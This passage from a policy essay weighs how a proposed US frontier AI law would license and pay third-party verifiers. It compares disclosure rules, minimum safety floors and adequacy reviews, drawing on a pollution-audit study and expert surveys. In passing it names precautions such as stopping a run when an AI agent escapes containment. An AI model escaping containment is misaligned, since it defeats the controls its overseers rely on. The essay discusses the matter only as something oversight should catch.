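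The threat of losing a licence is meant to counter that temptation, but disasters are too rare to expose a bad verifier quickly. A verifier that approved a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. The under secretary could revoke its licence sooner, but only after finding other evidence against it. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt a careful verifier, and few would take the job. Fathom describes the verifiers it wants as "accountable for real-world outcomes", but with this much protection they would mostly be accountable to the official who issues the licences.

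A central fund would address the payment problem better. The bill already charges large developers a fee for registration, and Congress could charge them for verification in the same way. The under secretary would then assign verifiers at random, perhaps for several years at a time, since learning how a frontier developer works takes a lot of work. Random assignment would also make it harder for an administration to send a hostile reviewer to a company it disliked.

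Random assignment, however, needs a reasonable number of verifiers. At least 34 audit firms worked in the Gujarat study each year. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the shortage of auditors among its most urgent challenges. There are also only a few very large developers, so a verifier might have two clients and lose half its income if one left. Some experts would also have worked for the companies they were auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, but strict ones would shrink the pool of auditors further.

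There is also no agreed standard to audit against. A plant's particle readings could be compared with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a second reading could show that the first was false. If a second reviewer disagrees about whether Heron's safeguards are acceptable, it is hard to tell which reviewer is wrong. The bill tells compliance auditors to follow "generally accepted" approaches, but few exist for AI auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies. Such a body could at least punish auditors for obvious failures, like never opening the test records.

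The one change Fathom itself wants to the bill is to give the government more ways to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A deadline for each recommended correction, with a daily fine for missing it, would provide much of this power.

### What experts recommend

Experts tend to rate outside audits highly. Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts came from fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. Three measures stood out:

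- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information
- third-party audits of models before release
- risk assessments before release

More than 60% of survey respondents agreed that each of these measures would be effective in all four risk areas covered, and more than 40% included each one in their preferred combination.

The survey is useful for finding measures that people from different fields think are worth trying. But it came out before any American state had a frontier AI law in force, so the experts were predicting how such measures would work. Some experts may also have known much more about one kind of risk than others.

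*Frontier AI Auditing* is a more recent statement of expert support, with more than 40 authors, but it isn't a survey. Its authors chose to contribute to a paper in favour of auditing, and some work for organisations that evaluate AI models. According to its notes, being an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

Opinion is least reliable on the kind of details that decided the result in Gujarat. An expert asked in 1996 whether independent pollution audits were a good idea would reasonably have said yes, without considering who paid the auditors. Specialists can also be badly wrong about numbers, as forecasters were when they overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial. But the regulators, auditors and plants in Gujarat all told the researchers that the existing audits were unreliable, and they were right. The opinions of people who have worked under the Illinois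 law for a few years may therefore be more reliable than today's predictions, especially if they can answer anonymously.

### Three mixed designs

The government can add to a disclosure law without putting a single score in charge of every release. It can specify how developers test, set a minimum level of precautions, or have someone review whether the precautions are adequate:

| Design | What happens to Heron | Weakness it repairs | Weakness it leaves |
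|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with required test methods | The developer runs the same biology test as its rivals, at full strength, and publishes the 62% | Easy tests and scores that nobody can compare | The company can release Heron anyway |
| Disclosure with a minimum floor | The law requires filters on any model that outscores experts | Frameworks that promise almost nothing | Dangers and precautions that the rule leaves out |
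| Disclosure with adequacy review | A verifier rejects the 90% threshold and asks for filters | Weak frameworks and outdated tests | Lenient, inconsistent or scarce reviewers |

Required test methods are the smallest change, and they would help the readers of system cards most. They would also make it harder to hide a bad result by choosing another test. But they would not fix the main weakness of disclosure, which is that customers have little reason to avoid a model that endangers strangers. The regulator would also have to keep replacing tests.

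A floor lets compliance auditors check a company against requirements it didn't write. It works best for precautions that an inspector can observe, such as cutting hacking tests off from the internet or stopping a run when an agent escapes. The filter rule in the table is harder to enforce because it depends on a test score, which brings back some of the problems of a benchmark. Companies might also treat the floor as all they need to do. Even so, the floor would limit how far a company could weaken its framework, whether or not the company announced the change.

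Adequacy review is the most flexible of the three and depends most on the people involved. Reviewers could respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the law passed, but the review could also become an expensive formality. Whether it does depends largely on who chooses the reviewer, who pays and whether anyone repeats the work.

The three designs can support each other. If every developer runs the same core tests, a second team can rerun a random fifth of them and compare the scores, which restores part of what made the Gujarat rechecks work. Minimum requirements also prevent even the most lenient verifier from approving a company with no serious precautions.

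The FRONTIER Act already combines minimum requirements for frameworks with adequacy reviews, and the requirements would come first. The under secretary would have 180 days to write them. Compliance audits would be due a year after the law passed, but adequacy reviews would not be due until a year after the first verifier with capacity for a client got its licence. That order suits a field with few qualified reviewers. Until those reviews took place, though, a framework like Heron's would pass its audit unless the minimum requirements ruled out a 90% threshold.
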